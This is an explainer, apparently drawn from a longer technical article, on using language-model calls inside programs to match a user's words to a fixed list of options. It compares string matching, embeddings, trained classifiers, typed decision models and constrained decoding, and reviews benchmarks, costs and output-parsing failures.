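# Matching a user's words to a fixed list of options with a language model call inside a program

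## What an inline matching call is and where programs use one

A language model takes in text and continues it. An *inline call* is a request that a running program makes to a language model. The program uses the reply as a value, as it would use the result of a database query. Some inline calls condense a text for the program's next step. Others are *matching calls*, in which the reply must be one item from a fixed list or a statement that none fits. The items are the *options*, and each stands for something the program can act on, such as a lamp or a queue for support tickets.

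Take a home program that holds four lights under the names `living_floor_lamp`, `living_ceiling`, `study_desk_lamp` and `hall_light`. Its user says "the lamp by the sofa". An exact lookup compares that phrase with the four names and finds no match. A search for the single word "lamp" finds two, one of them in the wrong room. The developer could store "sofa" as a synonym, and that would work until somebody said "the tall one next to the couch". So the program passes the phrase to a model:

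```
lights = {
  living_floor_lamp: "the standing lamp next to the living-room sofa",
  living_ceiling:    "the ceiling light in the living room",
  study_desk_lamp:   "the small lamp on the desk in the study",
  hall_light:        "the light in the entrance hall"
}
phrase  = "the lamp by the sofa"
context = "The user is in the living room. All four lights are off."

reply = ask_model(phrase, context, lights, or_else = "none")

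if reply in lights:       switch_on(reply)
else if reply == "none":  ask_user("Which light do you mean?")
else:                     log_error(reply)
```

The call has five parts. The *input* is the user's phrase. The *context* is the other information the program passes, here the user's location and the state of the lights. The *options* are the four lights, plus `none` for when no light fits. Each has an *option name*, which the code uses, and an *option definition*, a sentence that says when the option applies. The *reply* is the value the model returns. The *code that acts on the reply* has three branches here, only one of which controls a light.

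The model has no access to the floor plan or to what the user called the lamp yesterday unless the program includes them in the request. If the words "next to the living-room sofa" were deleted from the first definition, the model could only guess from the general fact that floor lamps often stand beside sofas. In a house with its sofa in the study, that guess would switch on the wrong lamp. A developer testing the call in the room can easily miss this problem because they can see where the sofa is.

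The program usually acts on the reply without anyone reading it. In a chat, a person who gets an odd answer can ask again, but here `switch_on(reply)` runs as soon as the reply arrives. A user can see that the wrong lamp came on, but a support ticket in the wrong queue can sit there for days.

### How the answer gets out of the model

Language models work in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. An *option probability* is the probability the model gives to one option on the list, usually after rescaling so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1.

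A *readout* is the way a program gets its answer from these numbers. With a text readout, the model writes a reply and the program parses it, for instance by looking for an option name. Constrained decoding restricts the reply to a set format by blocking every token that would break it at each step, so the model can write `hall_light` but not "Sure, the hall light!". With a probability readout, the program compares the option probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. It picks the option with the highest probability, or does something more careful when no option stands out.

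### Who writes such calls

A developer usually adds an inline matching call where a program needs a rule too fuzzy to write by hand. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a conference talk, describes a customer-support program in which a model estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund. Ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. If the model wrongly answers "yes", the program might refund a customer who never asked, but the code still keeps the refund within the limit.

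An agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop and acts on the results of its earlier steps, can also write the call. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for prompts too long for a model to take in at once. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python environment that also contains a function for querying a model. The main model starts with only a few facts about the variable, such as its length and opening characters, and writes code to inspect it, split it and query a model about the pieces. Each round, the system runs the code and adds only a short extract of the printed output to the main model's history. The loop ends when the code sets a variable named `Final`.

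Code can make the call many times in a loop. In OOLONG, one of the tests Zhang and colleagues used, the model gets a long list of questions and has to answer something that depends on the category of nearly every one. A program can label each question with a separate call and then count the labels in code. GPT-5, then a frontier model, scored 44.0 when it was given the list directly, 36.0 when it could write code but not call a model from it, and 56.0 when its code could call the smaller GPT-5-mini. On a harder version about pairs of entries, the three scores were 0.1, 43.9 and 58.0, so the code alone accounted for most of the gain there. Both tests are small (50 tasks and 20 queries). In such a system, the individual labels can stay in variables that neither a person nor the main model ever reads.

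Database systems make these calls in bulk. *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduces LOTUS, an open-source system whose queries can contain conditions in plain English. A semantic operator is a counterpart of a standard database operation, with a natural-language expression where the formal condition would stand:

- A semantic filter keeps the rows for which the model finds the condition true. In the reference method, this takes one model call per row.
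- A semantic join takes two tables and keeps the pairs of rows that satisfy the condition, at one call per pair.
- A semantic map produces a new value for each row, again at one call per row.

Suppose the home program has logged 1,000 phrases. A semantic join of that log with the table of four lights, on the condition "this phrase refers to this light", takes 4,000 calls, each with a yes-or-no reply. The join can return two lights for one phrase, or none, whereas a matching call would return a single answer. LOTUS also has faster methods, with statistical guarantees about how far their results may differ from those of the reference method. Its developers measured speedups of up to 1,000 times.

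### Typed decision models

Since September 2026, developers have also been able to make a matching call with a model that does only matching. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines a typed decision model as one that takes a *state*, which may be free text or a structured record, and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options that the caller declares in the request. The model returns a probability for each option and writes no text. A conventional classifier also returns probabilities over labels, but its developers fix the labels when they train it, whereas the caller of a typed decision model can change the options with each request.

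TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, released the first commercial one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, had earlier worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the methods that taught language models to follow instructions. The company calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive judgement. Willison (2026) prefers "decision model" in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, and that name has spread.

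TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, lists three question types. Applied to the lights, they look like this:

| Type | A question about the user's phrase | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of the four lights does the user mean? | the chosen option, a probability for each option, a confidence value |
| Score | How bright should the light be, from 0 (dim) to 3 (full)? | a position on the scale, a probability for each level, a confidence value |
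| Noul | Does the user want to change a light at all? | one number from 0 to 1 |

"Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution for yes-or-no events. A later version added a type that marks a rectangle in an image. One request can carry many questions, and the model evaluates each against the same state, without influence from the others. The answers can therefore contradict each other. For example, the model can answer "which room?" with the study and "which light?" with `living_floor_lamp`. The surrounding code has to catch such contradictions.

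A sample reply from TypeSafe's quick start, reproduced in the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド*, shows what the program receives. A customer writes that they have been unable to connect a payment account for three days and are losing sales. When asked which team should take the ticket, Jev returns probabilities of 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales, with a confidence of 0.596. The confidence is lower than the top probability because it summarizes how concentrated the whole distribution is. A developer who confuses the two when setting a threshold will pass on far more or far fewer tickets than intended.

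TypeSafe's *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output. Almeida also writes that Jev "never makes type errors" and "can't hallucinate". The first claim means that the answer always comes from the caller's list, but that answer can still be wrong. In *Decision Models*, Zhang and Qi (2026) tested Jev on 1,000 cases. It returned a valid answer every time, but 62 of the answers were wrong. Whether those 62 count as hallucinations depends on the definition. In the home program, a valid but wrong answer is worse than gibberish because it passes the `reply in lights` check and the program turns on the wrong lamp.

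Jev also doesn't give a reason for its choice. Rao (2026) concludes in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* that the caller becomes responsible for supplying the right context. Rao also says that developers like the determinism of such models, but only the format is fully deterministic, while the answers are nearly so. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated an identical request.

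Competitors followed within weeks. Willison (2026), in *Release*, noted on 6 October that OpenAI had released a "Jev-style" Decisions API (an API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another), with the same three question types and image input, at 10 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, lists the three uses as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. OpenAI made the API generally available on 22 October, and its announcement, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), says the service runs on the company's GPT-6 Luna model and answers up to ten times faster than Luna does through OpenAI's ordinary text interface. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reports that Microsoft's competing model, Microsoft-Decision-1, is for routing, classification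 and similar work. Cloudflare also has a competing model, named Clef.

Tang and Zheng count at least fifteen open imitations of Jev, which show that the interface itself requires little. SemIf-4B, for example, uses the ordinary open model Qwen3.5-4B with no further training. Its software labels the options with letters and compares the model's probabilities for those letters. Other imitations train the model for the job first, or score a special marker placed at each option. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, so outsiders can't tell how closely these imitations match its internal design. Tang and Zheng trace nearly every component to earlier work. They reviewed 28 papers, all from the first nine days after the release, and found no sign that the typed readout by itself makes answers more accurate. The clearest gains were in speed and cost.

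### What developers use them for

Ling, Xue and Ye (2026), in *Jev in the Wild*, counted 2,170 public projects that used Jev by 22 September 2026, a week after its release. They searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for keywords and for traces of Jev in code. An agent running a GPT-6 Luna model then inspected each candidate, kept it only if the code or documentation showed Jev at work on a concrete task, and labelled what it was for. A second agent reviewed the main decisions. (Sorting each project into one of 18 subcategories is, of course, a matching call.)

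Choice, the question type for matching calls, appears in 81.0% of the projects, Noul in 72.2% and Score in 45.4%. Most projects combine at least two of these types. 77% of the projects use Jev to judge whether an input has some attribute, 52% to score or rank, and 31% to select an action. The projects are spread across eight fields of application, and the largest, content and expert tasks, has 17.8% of them.

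These figures come from a week of enthusiasm about the release. Of the 2,170 repositories, 1,865 did not exist before it, and the largest subcategory is games and simulation. One project Willison collected in the same days uses Jev to decide how many blanks to add to a string. Ling and colleagues excluded generic developer tools, yet 175 projects are labelled "SDKs & Tools", so either the filter missed some or some labels are wrong. The data also leave out private and commercial programs. The 81% is good evidence that developers who try a typed decision model soon want it to choose from a list, but weak evidence about what runs in production.

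In one public production case, AI Engineer reports that the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. TypeSafe says that switching from a Google model to Jev cut the token cost of the first step by 88%. Willison had written in September that he hoped nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants, because a bare number can hide any amount of bias.

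How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the program does with it, and Tang and Zheng sort the early applications by that use. The lamp call replaces one step in a fixed sequence. An agent that chooses each move with a matching call uses the model as a controller, so an early mistake changes the situation for every later choice. Other programs use the call to screen a second model's output, and can pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. Researchers use the answers as data, for example when coding police reports of car crashes, where an error that is always in the same direction can do more harm than a larger number of random errors.

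### How a call goes wrong

The model may choose the wrong option, and the code will act on it just as it would on the right one. It may also return something the code cannot read, such as a polite sentence with the lamp's name misspelled. If the list has no option for "none of these", "turn up the radio" will switch on a light, because an out-of-scope request still gets one of the four answers. "The living-room light" fits two options, and a reply that names only one doesn't show that the other also fits. A badly chosen option name can lead the model to depart from the option's definition. The model can also be poorly calibrated, stating high confidence in wrong answers. When the call condenses a text instead of choosing from a list, the summary may omit the one fact the next step needs, or include one that was never in the text.

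## Choosing between string matching, embeddings, a trained classifier and a language model

Many programs can match a phrase to an option without a language model. Exact lookup, edit distance and embedding similarity cost almost nothing per request. A trained classifier is also cheap to run, but it needs labeled examples first. A typed decision model or a general language model needs only the option definitions, but costs more per call.

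### Comparing spelling

An exact lookup can use a table of synonyms that maps "lamp by sofa" to `living_floor_lamp`. The program standardizes each phrase before looking it up, for example by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation and "the". The lookup is practically instant, and if the wrong lamp comes on, a developer can read the table to see why. An exact lookup is enough when the wording comes from a closed set, such as product codes or menu labels.

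A synonym table also saves calls in a program that uses a model, because people repeat themselves. Once the user has confirmed what "the lamp by the sofa" means, the program can store the phrase with its match and skip the model next time. It shouldn't store "the other one", which can mean a different light an hour later.

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Hal light" is one edit away from "hall light", so this method catches typing errors. It doesn't work for "the lamp by the sofa". When the underscores in the option names are replaced with spaces, that phrase is 16 edits from "hall light", 17 from "living ceiling" and 18 from each of the two lamps, so a program that chose the nearest name would turn on the hall light. Developers usually set a limit of one or two edits and treat anything further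 away as no match. Even this limit can allow a wrong match on some lists, since "wall light" is only one edit from "hall light".

String matching also works poorly when a language model wrote the text to be matched. Cao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Local Life Service Recommendation with Agentic Reasoning in Large Language Model*, built a recommender for Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants, hotels and other local services. Their model names the category of service that a user probably wants next, and the Shanghai data contain 422 categories. The model might write "a dessert shop specializing in Taiwanese taro balls and mango pomelo sago", while the list has "Hong Kong and Taiwanese Desserts". Matching the model's wording exactly against the category names gave an accuracy of about 0.39.

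The full system, which uses embeddings to find the closest category, reached 0.61. The embedding model also helped grade the recommender's answers during training, so better matching doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the remaining errors are presumably wrong guesses about what the user wanted, which no matching method can fix.

### Comparing meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

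```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
          = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²) )
```

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The home program would embed the four option definitions once and store the vectors. It would then embed each new phrase, compare it with the four stored vectors, and pick the option with the highest cosine. "The lamp by the sofa" should come out closest to "the standing lamp next to the living-room sofa", and so should "the light beside the couch", even though it shares hardly any words with that definition.

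The cosine compares only the two texts, so the user's location has no effect unless the program adds it to the phrase before embedding it. "Not the lamp by the sofa" uses nearly the same words as the original request, so its vector will probably be close to that of the same definition. The developer has to find a sensible cut-off by trying real phrases, because a cosine of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. Embeddings are enough when the options are about clearly different things and a mistake does little harm. They can also narrow a long list to a few candidates for a model to choose from.

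### Learning from labelled examples

A trained classifier learns from phrases that people have already matched to the right option. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, can take embeddings as input. It gives option k the score wₖ · x + bₖ, where x is the phrase's embedding and training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. *Fine-tuning* also adjusts the weights of the model that processes the text. BERT and its successor DeBERTa, which process text but don't generate it, are common choices.

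If the training examples include "the couch light" and "the tall one in the living room", both labelled `living_floor_lamp`, the classifier will probably get "the lamp by the sofa" right. It needs no option definition, because the examples already link the couch to that lamp. If the sofa moves to the study, labels that depend on its position become wrong, and adding a fifth light requires new examples and retraining. Few households will ever produce several hundred labelled commands, but a company that has sorted support tickets into the same twelve queues for years already has that many labelled examples.

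### Models that read the options

The inner workings of a typed decision model can be surprisingly close to embedding similarity. Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, trained five readouts on the same language model and the same data to find out which design choices matter. In the simplest of them, the model reads the context, the question and all the options as one text. The readout takes one vector for the question and one for each option, and scores each option like this:

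```
score(option) = s × cos(question vector, option vector)
```

Here s is a learned scale factor, capped at 100, and softmax turns the scores into option probabilities. The model computes the option vectors after it has processed the user's phrase and the context, so the information that the user is in the living room can affect every score. An ordinary embedding model computes the vector for "the ceiling light in the living room" before it receives the user's phrase.

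With a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, all five readouts scored between 81.3% and 82.0% on the kinds of data they had trained on, even though one of them adds about fifty times as many parameters as the simple cosine design. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead added 4 points on those data and 11 points on sources kept out of training. A developer comparing decision models should therefore look at the underlying language model before the details of the readout.

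A general language model can read the same context and options, and can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. Given a log of recent commands, it could work out which light "the one I turned off before dinner" refers to. It can also write a question for the user in the same call. Matching "the lamp by the sofa" doesn't require either ability if the definitions mention the sofa.

### Six hundred requests and 150 options

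In October 2026, Rafe and Das compared most of these methods in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They sent the same requests to eight decision-model checkpoints from six families, including Jev, and to four open language models with 14 to 31 billion parameters. They also trained classifiers on each dataset's labelled examples and scored them on the same test items. They didn't test any frontier language models, so the results don't show how well the largest models would perform.

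Three of the datasets resemble the work of a matching call:

- CLINC-150 contains requests to a virtual assistant. The test used 600 of them, four for each of 150 intents, and every request came with all 150 options. (An *intent* is the thing a user wants done.)
- Banking77 contains questions from bank customers. The test used 616 of them, each with 77 options.
- The workflow set, called typed-decisions, has 2,000 decisions about 400 synthetic records from customer service, invoice processing, security incidents and the logs of AI agents. Each decision has between two and five options.

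Rafe and Das also tested a zero-shot entailment classifier. This is a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it treats each option definition as a sentence that might follow from the request. "Zero-shot" means that it has seen no examples of the task. The main accuracies were:

| Method | Trained on the task's labels | CLINC-150 | Banking77 | Workflow set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
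| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | yes | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.793 |
| Regression on small embeddings | yes | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.702 |
| Gemma-4-31B | no | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.741 |
| Jev | no | 0.913 | 0.821 | 0.732 |
| Kev-9B, an open decision model | Banking77 only | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.680 |
| Zero-shot entailment classifier | no | 0.507 | 0.683 | 0.411 |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa came first on all three test sets. On CLINC-150 it beat Gemma-4-31B by about seven requests out of 600, which could be chance. On Banking77 it got nearly 13 more requests right in every hundred than Jev or Gemma did. Regression on small embeddings, a much simpler classifier, did nearly as well as DeBERTa on both of these sets of short requests, but fell 9 points behind it on the workflow set, where the answer depends on a whole record. Household commands look much more like the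 short requests.

Gemma beat Jev on CLINC-150 by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and the two did about equally well on the other tests. Qwen3-14B did much worse than both. Comparing "a language model" with "a decision model" is therefore not very useful, and a developer has to test the particular model the program will call.

Training labels don't help if the input doesn't contain the answer. Rafe and Das also asked the models to read a discussion between Wikipedia editors and predict whether it would end in a personal attack. Guessing would score 0.5 on this set. The best model without training labels scored 0.588, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.592.

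### What the answers cost

On CLINC-150, Jev took a median of 148 milliseconds and cost 11 cents per thousand requests, while Gemma-4-31B cost 29 cents. Most of the cost comes from including all 150 definitions in every request. On the workflow set, which has short lists and five questions per record, Jev cost less than a tenth as much, at 0.79 cents per thousand decisions. The same service took 248 milliseconds from a second location instead of 139, so part of the delay is the network.

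How the program reads the model's answers greatly affects speed. Gemma took 28 seconds per request to write out its answers to the five questions about a workflow record, running on a rented A100 graphics processor without some of the usual optimizations. When the program read the answers from the model's probabilities instead, Gemma took 0.67 seconds and cost about a third as much, with practically the same accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched on cost 62 cents per thousand decisions, nearly 80 times as much as Jev, and was no more accurate on this set.

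The fine-tuned DeBERTa answered a CLINC-150 request in about 58 milliseconds on an L4, a smaller graphics processor. At the $0.48 an hour that Rafe and Das assume for an L4, a thousand such requests cost less than one cent, but only while the processor is busy. For a home program with 100 requests a day, keeping an L4 running would cost $11.52 a day, while Jev would cost about one cent a day, even with 150 options. Regression on small embeddings avoids this problem because it can run on an ordinary computer.

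### When reasoning helps

In November 2026, Zhang and Qi compared eleven configurations of decision models and language models, but no trained classifier, on their 1,000 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning came first with 97.1%, followed by Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning at 96.5%. StartLux Instant, a decision model, reached 95.3% with a median wait of 0.084 seconds. Jev reached 93.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning reached 78.2%.

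The overall figures mix nine kinds of task, and only some of them resemble a matching call. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 26% to 100% on arithmetic questions, but only from 92.5% to 96.9% on classification and routing. There it still trailed Jev (98.1%) and StartLux Instant (99.4%), which wrote out no reasoning. A long chain of reasoning is probably a waste of money for a call that only has to identify which light or queue a user means.

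Half of the 160 classification and routing cases come from Banking77, where Jev scored 0.821 in the other benchmark. Here it missed three of the 160, so it got at least 77 of the 80 banking questions right. Zhang and Qi picked their cases by hand and gave the models 2 to 20 options per choice, while Rafe and Das gave them all 77. The two studies also used slightly different versions of Jev, but the shorter lists are the most likely reason for the bulk of the difference in scores.

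### When to train a classifier

The results of Rafe and Das lead to a rule for choosing between these methods. A trained classifier is the right choice if the list of options is stable, the program has labelled traffic and the input determines the label. A decision model or a language model is the right choice if there are no labels, or if the options change faster than anyone can retrain a classifier. The four lights fit the second case, since every house has different lights and nobody has labelled commands for this one.

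*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) supports this with real traffic from a smartwatch voice assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The study collected 3,030 different utterances that the assistant's existing software had failed to match with enough confidence. About 71% of these weren't meant for the assistant. The microphone had picked up the radio, for instance, or a conversation with somebody else in the room.

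The first filter has to detect whether the user was talking to the assistant. The researchers measured this with F1, which falls when a filter lets through background speech or drops real requests. Logistic regression on embeddings scored 0.852, and the best language model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored 0.818. Qwen 3.5 4B, with examples in its prompt, let nearly everything through, and its accuracy of 0.448 was lower than a program would get by ignoring every utterance.

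In a second step, the methods matched each real request to one of 18 skills, such as phone calls or the weather, or to one of two labels for requests that the assistant couldn't handle. The gap widened to 0.810 against 0.727. The classifiers took about 40 milliseconds per utterance, almost all for the embedding, and the language models took 200 to 900 milliseconds.

This test compared classifiers trained on four fifths of the data with three small language models that saw a few examples at most. Two of the language models had about 4 billion parameters, and the third was GPT-4.1 nano. A larger one might well have outperformed the classifiers. The more useful finding for a developer is that the classifiers needed little data. In the second step, which had about 890 utterances, each classifier learned 20 labels from roughly 700 examples.

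A developer without labelled data can start with a language model, log its answers, have people correct a sample and train a classifier later. Results on the workflow set suggest that a classifier can learn a lot even from uncorrected labels. The set's reference answers are the average of three samples from a language model of roughly 4 billion parameters. DeBERTa, with less than half a billion parameters, agreed with that average in 79.3% of cases. A fresh sample from the larger model agreed in 73.5%, according to the dataset's documentation. But these figures measure only agreement, and a classifier trained this way will also learn the larger model's mistakes.

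### What a public benchmark can't tell a developer

A model may have trained on material very similar to the test. Decider-2b, a small open decision model, scored 0.803 at recognizing emotions in social media posts, while Jev scored 0.504. Decider-2b's training data included other posts from the same collection. On a different collection, which decider-2b's developers don't mention in their published training list or elsewhere, decider-2b scored 0.618 and Jev 0.604, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jev's training data is unpublished, so nobody outside TypeSafe can check it for similar overlap.

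Public tests also contain an artificial mix of requests. The CLINC-150 test has four requests for each intent, whereas most of what reached the voice assistant's fallback was noise. A method that is excellent at telling 150 intents apart could still annoy users of a wrist-worn assistant by responding to speech from a television.

Public benchmark results are useful for deciding which two or three methods to try, but they don't cover the program's own options and requests. An accuracy of 0.94 on another list can't show that the definition of `living_floor_lamp` leaves out where the lamp stands, or that the family calls the hall light "the lantern". It also counts turning on the wrong lamp the same as issuing a wrong refund. Rafe and Das themselves advise checking the choice on a labelled sample of the program's own requests.

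### Sending only the doubtful cases to a model

A program doesn't have to pick one method for all its inputs. The lights could use three in a row:

```
if phrase in synonyms:
    light = synonyms[phrase]
else if exactly one name is within one edit of phrase:
    light = that name
else:
    light = ask_model(phrase, context, lights, or_else = "none")
```

In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on a much larger matching problem. An *ontology* here is a structured vocabulary of a field, and aligning two ontologies means finding the entries that stand for the same thing. The researchers used LogMap, a conventional matcher that compares names and the structure around them. It settles most pairs by itself and marks the uncertain ones. For each uncertain pair, a program sent a language model the two names with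 their synonyms and broader categories, and asked whether they meant the same thing.

One task was to match 2,755 entries for mouse anatomy with 3,313 for human anatomy. Of the more than nine million possible pairs, LogMap marked 259 as uncertain. On its own, it accepted all 259, and 94 of them were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models tested, accepted 95% of the correct pairs and rejected 74% of the wrong ones. There were 9,279 uncertain pairs across all nine tasks. At the reported price of 2 to 3 cents per thousand requests, the model could check them all for about 30 cents at most.

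The finished alignments improved modestly, with the average F1 score over the nine tasks rising from 0.737 to 0.749, though the score fell in two tasks. On average, the share of accepted pairs that were correct rose from 0.811 to 0.851, while the share of all correct pairs that the system found fell from 0.691 to 0.683. Still, in the field's 2025 competition, the combined system came second out of ten on a set of five biomedical tasks, where LogMap alone came fifth.

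The gain is small partly because most of the errors never reach the model. If LogMap has confidently rejected a correct pair, or never considered it, the model can't correct the mistake. Similarly, when a visitor asks for the "wall light", meaning the lamp in the study, the edit-distance step switches on the hall light and the program never calls the model.

The cheap first step can also be a small model. Rafe and Das write the accuracy of such a pair as

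```
A = A₁ + e × d
```

where A₁ is the accuracy of the first model alone, e is the share of cases it passes on, and d is how much more accurate the second model is on those cases. On CLINC-150, a small open model called this-that-model-1.0 scored 0.863 alone. When it passed the quarter of requests it was least sure about to Jev, the pair reached 0.927, so Jev must have been about 26 points more accurate on that quarter. The pair did at least as well as Jev alone, at 43% of the cost.

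That small model was derived from one trained on CLINC-150, so it was good at identifying which requests it could handle. Kev-9B, which had no such training, passed 56% of the requests on to Jev. Using the pair cost 8% more than sending every request straight to Jev and was no more accurate.

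## Fixing the form of the answer

Whichever model answers the call, the program has to turn the reply into a value the code can use. Suppose the developer sends the user's phrase, the context and the four definitions, asks "Which light does the user mean?" and says nothing about the format. The model picks the right lamp, but it could write that answer in at least four ways:

1. `living_floor_lamp`
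2. `The floor lamp.`
3. `living_floor_lamp: the standing lamp next to the living-room sofa`
4. `{"light": "living_floor_lamp"}` inside a code fence, meaning a line of three backticks above it and another below

The fourth reply is in JSON, a text format with named fields that most programming languages can read. A person would take all four to mean the same thing, but the lamp that comes on depends on the parser:

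| Reply | Strict parser: must equal an option name | Loose parser: must contain exactly one option name | Silent default: anything unfamiliar becomes `hall_light` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name only | floor lamp | floor lamp | floor lamp |
| 2. Ordinary words | error | error | hall light |
| 3. Name and definition | error | floor lamp | hall light |
| 4. Fenced JSON | error | floor lamp | hall light |

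The strict parser rejects three good answers, but every rejection shows up in the error log. The loose parser accepts two of those three, but it would also treat "There's no balcony light, and living_floor_lamp is in another room" as a request for the floor lamp. The silent default, which can be as short as `lights.get(reply, "hall_light")`, does the most damage. It never causes an error, so to the developer the model just seems strangely bad at telling lamps apart.

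### Format failures in practice

The obvious remedy is to specify a format in the prompt. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how well nine OpenAI and Anthropic models follow such instructions. Each model answered questions in three steps, and the prompt for each step included a *schema*, a formal description of the fields the reply must have. A program then checked each reply against the schema.

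Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6-sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which put all 475 of its first attempts in a code fence. Fences accounted for 60.5% of all failures. In 29 of its 40 failures, GPT-4o returned the schema itself instead of an answer.

When Verma removed the fences, only 48.0% of the fenced replies passed the check. Nearly all the others contained a text field longer than the schema allowed. Only eight of the 1,126 failures came from a value outside a fixed list. A matching call returns one value from a fixed list and no long text, so it should fail far less often once the program strips the fence.

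Some models do get the value itself wrong, though. Rafe and Das asked their language models for a JSON object with a probability for each option. They replaced the option names with neutral keys such as o1 and o2, and scored an unreadable reply as if the model had given every option the same probability. On the 600 CLINC-150 requests, Qwen3.6-27B wrote the key followed by its definition 160 times, like the third reply above, and its accuracy was 0.683. When the researchers accepted such keys, its accuracy rose to 0.907, close to Jev's 0.913. A developer who saw only the first figure would probably have rejected a good model.

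Mistral-Small-24B returned no readable JSON for 235 of the 2,000 workflow decisions. On a six-option emotion test, it added the definition to the key in 382 of 498 answers and scored 0.243. Reading its option probabilities directly raised the score to 0.454. Gemma-4-31B left at most 0.7% of the decisions on any test unusable. Counting a particular model's unreadable replies is the only way to find out how it behaves.

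These models were already working under a schema that fixed the shape of the JSON object but evidently let them write any text as the key. Numbers caused a similar problem, because a field that accepts any number will accept 85 as well as 0.85. Qwen3-14B returned probabilities that didn't add up to 1 in 4,601 of 10,004 answers, 3,525 of them because it had used percentages.

### How constrained decoding works

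A schema for a matching call should therefore list the permitted values. For the lights, it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "light": { "enum": ["living_floor_lamp", "living_ceiling",
                        "study_desk_lamp", "hall_light", "none"] }
  },
  "required": ["light"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word `enum` means that the value must be one of the strings in the list. Constrained decoding enforces this while the model writes:

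1. The software turns the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that covers every text the schema permits. Apart from differences in spacing, this one permits five texts.
2. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to one of those texts. It *masks* all the others. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the mask as a number added to each token's raw score, 0 for an allowed token and minus infinity for any other. Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a probability of zero.
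3. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is *renormalization*.
4. It picks a token, appends it and returns to step 2 until the reply is complete.

If P is the model's own probability for a token, the new probability is

```
P_C(token) = P(token) / Z     for an allowed token
           = 0                for any other

Z = the sum of P over all allowed tokens
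```

Suppose the reply so far is `{"light": "` and the model puts 0.50 on `floor`, 0.40 on `living`, 0.05 on `study`, 0.03 on `hall` and 0.02 on `none`. No option name starts with `floor`, so the software masks it. The other four probabilities sum to Z = 0.50, and dividing them by Z gives 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. If the software picks `living`, only the continuations that spell `living_floor_lamp` or `living_ceiling` remain.

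*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the constraint permits that answer and everything before it stays the same. The probability of a complete answer after masking is its original probability divided by the Z of every step. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. But the probabilities of wrong answers can rise too, sometimes by much more.

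### What the constraint hides

Suppose the developer left `none` out of the schema, and a guest asks for "the lamp on the balcony". Left to itself, the model would put 0.90 on "there is no such lamp", 0.06 on `hall_light`, 0.03 on `living_ceiling` and 0.01 on `study_desk_lamp`. The constraint removes the first reply. Z is now 0.10, and the remaining probabilities become

```
hall_light       0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60
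living_ceiling   0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30
study_desk_lamp  0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10
```

The program receives a valid option with a probability of 0.60, twice that of the next one. The answer looks reasonable and doesn't show that the model gave the hall light a probability of only 0.06. A developer who runs the model on their own hardware can log Z and investigate requests where it is very low. Adding `none` to the list lets the model return a permitted answer when no lamp fits.

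Masking token by token can also change which option comes first. Imagine that the user asks for "the reading lamp" and the model, without a constraint, has these probabilities for complete replies:

| Reply | Model's own probability | After masking token by token | After comparing complete names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `living_reading_lamp` (doesn't exist) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `study_desk_lamp` | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
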